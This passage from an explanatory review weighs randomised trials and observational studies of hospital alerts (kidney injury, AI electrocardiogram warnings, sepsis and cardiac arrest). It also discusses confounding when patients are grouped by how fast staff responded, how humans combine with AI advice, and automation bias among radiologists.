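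Staff noticed the alerts and did slightly more for patients who had them, but those patients did no better. They may have done worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, so the apparent harm needs confirmation. It is still hard to dismiss, because a gap that large would seldom arise by chance (P = 0.003). The death rate without alerts was also the same as at these hospitals two years earlier, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low.

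Wilson and colleagues examined extra fluids, other drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts, but none explained the deaths. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to act for fear of legal trouble. If they acted out of fear, concern about accountability made staff respond too readily to alerts, the opposite of its suspected effect in Copenhagen.

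The most likely explanation for this trial's result is that no treatment has been proven to stop kidney injury in general, so staff could do little to help even when they recognised it sooner. False alarms cannot explain the result, since there were almost none. There was also room for improvement, because staff without the alert never recorded the injury in 37% of patients.

Adding a set of recommended steps to an alert has not solved this so far. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined a kidney alert with such a set, called a care bundle, for 2,208 patients in China. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' kidneys did not recover better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies of kidney injury alerts and found no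 reduction in deaths, but kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

The Yale team behind the six-hospital trial then tested a more specific alert for patients taking drugs that could harm their kidneys. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs in a trial with more than 5,000 participants. Outcomes improved only in a subgroup, which is weak evidence of a benefit, but the trial suggests that staff respond more usefully to an alert about something they can change.

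### Warnings from electrocardiograms

A trial in Taiwan had a better result with a much less accurate warning. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They enrolled 39 physicians and 15,965 of their patients. For half of the patients, the physician could read the model's report and got a warning message if the risk score was above that of 95% of the general population. About 9% of patients had such a score. The abstract describes the messages as flagging a high risk of death and mentions no specific treatment for physicians to give.

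| Deaths within 90 days | Alert group | Control group | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Patients with a high-risk ECG | 16.0% | 23.0% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Cardiac deaths among patients with a high-risk ECG | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

*Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract on the trial by Lin, Lin and Liu, reports that 709 patients in the alert group had a high-risk ECG. The seven-point difference therefore amounts to about 50 fewer deaths, or one for every 14 patients flagged. The flagged patients got more intensive care, more heart scans, more blood tests for salts such as potassium, and more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms.

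In the control group, 23% of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk died. If a warning counts as correct when the patient would otherwise die, these warnings were correct about as often as the Copenhagen alerts (18%). But checking on a patient down the corridor occupies a physician for much less time than a trip across the city. Some of the 77% who survived may also have needed the extra attention, so their warnings were not necessarily false alarms.

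Nobody knows exactly how the warnings saved lives. Cardiac deaths account for only about two of the seven percentage points by which mortality fell, although the warning was based on the heart. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* calls this uncertainty the trial's main limitation and notes that an alert typically led to a transfer to intensive care and greater awareness of the risk. The warning may have worked mostly by prompting staff to look again at patients who were sicker than they seemed. The size of the benefit also calls for caution, because the confidence interval for all patients only just excludes no effect and many of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the software.

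Researchers from the same hospital got a more limited result with a different ECG alert. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 inpatients to test an alert for a heart that pumps too weakly. The alert raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients but did not change deaths within 30 days. Doctors did not order more heart scans. Among flagged patients, they scanned 231 of 629 with the alert and found a weak heart in 79 of those scanned. Without the alert, they scanned 248 of 583 and found a weak heart in 50. The alert seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan. A month may have been too short for the extra diagnoses to affect survival.

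An ECG alert can also speed up a response the hospital already has in place. The 2025 review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* includes a trial of heart attack alerts in which emergency department patients waited 82 minutes for treatment when the alert was used and 96 minutes when it was not.

### Why fast responders can make an alert look good

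Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can prevent deaths. TREWS, a well-known sepsis alert system that uses machine learning, produced 31,591 alerts at five US hospitals over two years, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, so ignored alerts were not a big problem there. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

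Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alerts staff acted on within three hours with patients whose alerts staff did not act on in that time. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, treats this as evidence that the alert can improve outcomes. But both groups had the alert, so the comparison shows only how patients fared after fast and slow responses, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

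In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half have clear signs of sepsis and a 10% risk of dying. The other half have unclear signs and a 20% risk, perhaps because they have several illnesses at once. Staff respond promptly to 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones, but the speed of the response does not affect the risk of dying.

| | Clear signs | Unclear signs | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
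| Deaths after a prompt response | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) |
| Deaths after a slow response | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |

Prompt responses appear to lower the death rate by four points although they have no effect. The staff may differ too, since a ward too busy to answer an alert is probably slow with everything else. The bias can go in the opposite direction if staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, as Adams and colleagues did, but not for what a nurse saw and didn't record.

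A 2026 study of cardiac arrest alerts on hospital wards, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has a further problem because it grouped patients by how staff responded. The 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert formed the "AI-guided" group, and the other 1,497 formed the usual-care group. About 15 patients in the first group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 31 in the second. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would presumably count as usual care. If staff would otherwise have reassessed eight such patients that day, moving them to the AI-guided group would leave 23 arrests in each group.

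Randomisation avoids these problems because it determines who gets the alert before anyone responds to it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a plan for a randomised trial of such ward alerts.

The largest randomised sepsis trial, SCREEN, tested an alert based on a simple rule instead of AI. Under its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, 45 wards switched on the alert in random order, five every two months. The message "possible sepsis alert" went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, found that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital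 within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. In a randomised trial in Thailand, a machine-learning alert also changed care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving with the alert in use, compared with about 60% under standard care.

Other evidence on sepsis alerts points in the same direction but is weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of English hospital groups, found that deaths were already falling before some of the screening tools were introduced. After adjustment for this trend, a significant reduction remained in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool. Simple before-and-after comparisons, like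 the one at the 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals, cannot rule out such trends.

### What people add to a model's advice

These trials compare staff who have an alert with staff who do not. A harder test is whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to beat either alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

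The Uppsala trial fits this pattern. Staff chose better with the ranking than without it, but would have done better still by always following it. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes another example, an experiment with a large language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those who could use the model got a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. Working alone on the same cases, the model scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

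That model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models are much stronger, so physicians who use them in the same way may lose even more of the available benefit. But written cases contain all the relevant facts, already collected and organized. A dispatcher or ward doctor has to get those facts from a frightened caller or a confused patient, and may know things the model does not. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found is an average, and it does not justify letting a model decide alone where nobody has measured its performance.

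### When following the advice is the mistake

Besides ignoring good advice, clinicians can follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

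Disuse and automation bias call for opposite remedies if a service thinks only about how often staff comply. Let *G* be the total good from following every correct alert, and *H* the total harm from following every false or useless one. If staff follow a share *c* of the first kind and *f* of the second, the net benefit is

$$cG - fH$$

Persuading staff to follow more of all alerts raises both *c* and *f*, which helps if *G* is larger than *H* and does harm if *G* is smaller. With invented values of 10 for *G* and 15 for *H*, following 20% of all alerts gives a net loss of 1, and following 80% gives a net loss of 4. Following 80% of the correct alerts and 20% of the others gives a net gain of 5.

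Nearly every alert in the kidney trial was correct, but the death rates suggest that acting on alerts harmed patients at the two smaller hospitals. If so, better compliance there could have led to more deaths. A service should therefore find out whether following an alert helps patients before it tries to get staff to follow more of them.

### Features of alerts that help

The trials differ in their patients, conditions and hospitals as well as their alerts, so comparing them can only suggest which features matter. Very few trials have varied only one feature.

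| Feature | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An effective response exists | Kidney alerts changed care with little benefit to patients, while sepsis alerts prompt early antibiotics | Fairly strong |
| The alert gives someone information they lack | The CONCERN icon shared nurses' worries, while Copenhagen's dispatchers had usually recognised the arrest | Moderate; no trial has isolated it |
| The alert names a specific action | The drug-specific kidney alert led doctors to stop more drugs, and instructions influenced people more than descriptions in the crisis hotline experiment | Good for changing behaviour, weak for helping patients |
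| The alert is usually correct | Nearly perfect kidney alerts did not help, while ECG warnings did although most flagged patients would have survived anyway | Strong evidence that accuracy is not enough |
| The alert interrupts | The pop-up worked far better than a note in the neurology trial, but the CONCERN icon worked without interrupting | Depends on how often staff look at the display |
| Staff are about to make the decision | Uppsala's staff usually followed a ranking they had asked for | Suggestive; no trial has varied the timing |
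| The alert uses AI instead of a simple rule | Simple rules helped in sepsis but not in kidney injury, and AI alerts also had mixed results | No clear advantage |
| Staff know who is accountable | No hospital trial here tested it | Unknown |

This comparison weakens the case that alerts fail to change decisions because staff don't trust them. Staff acted on ECG warnings even though most of the patients flagged would have survived, and they evaluated nearly nine in ten TREWS alerts even though most turned out not to be sepsis. In both cases the patient was already in the hospital, and staff could check the warning before taking major action.
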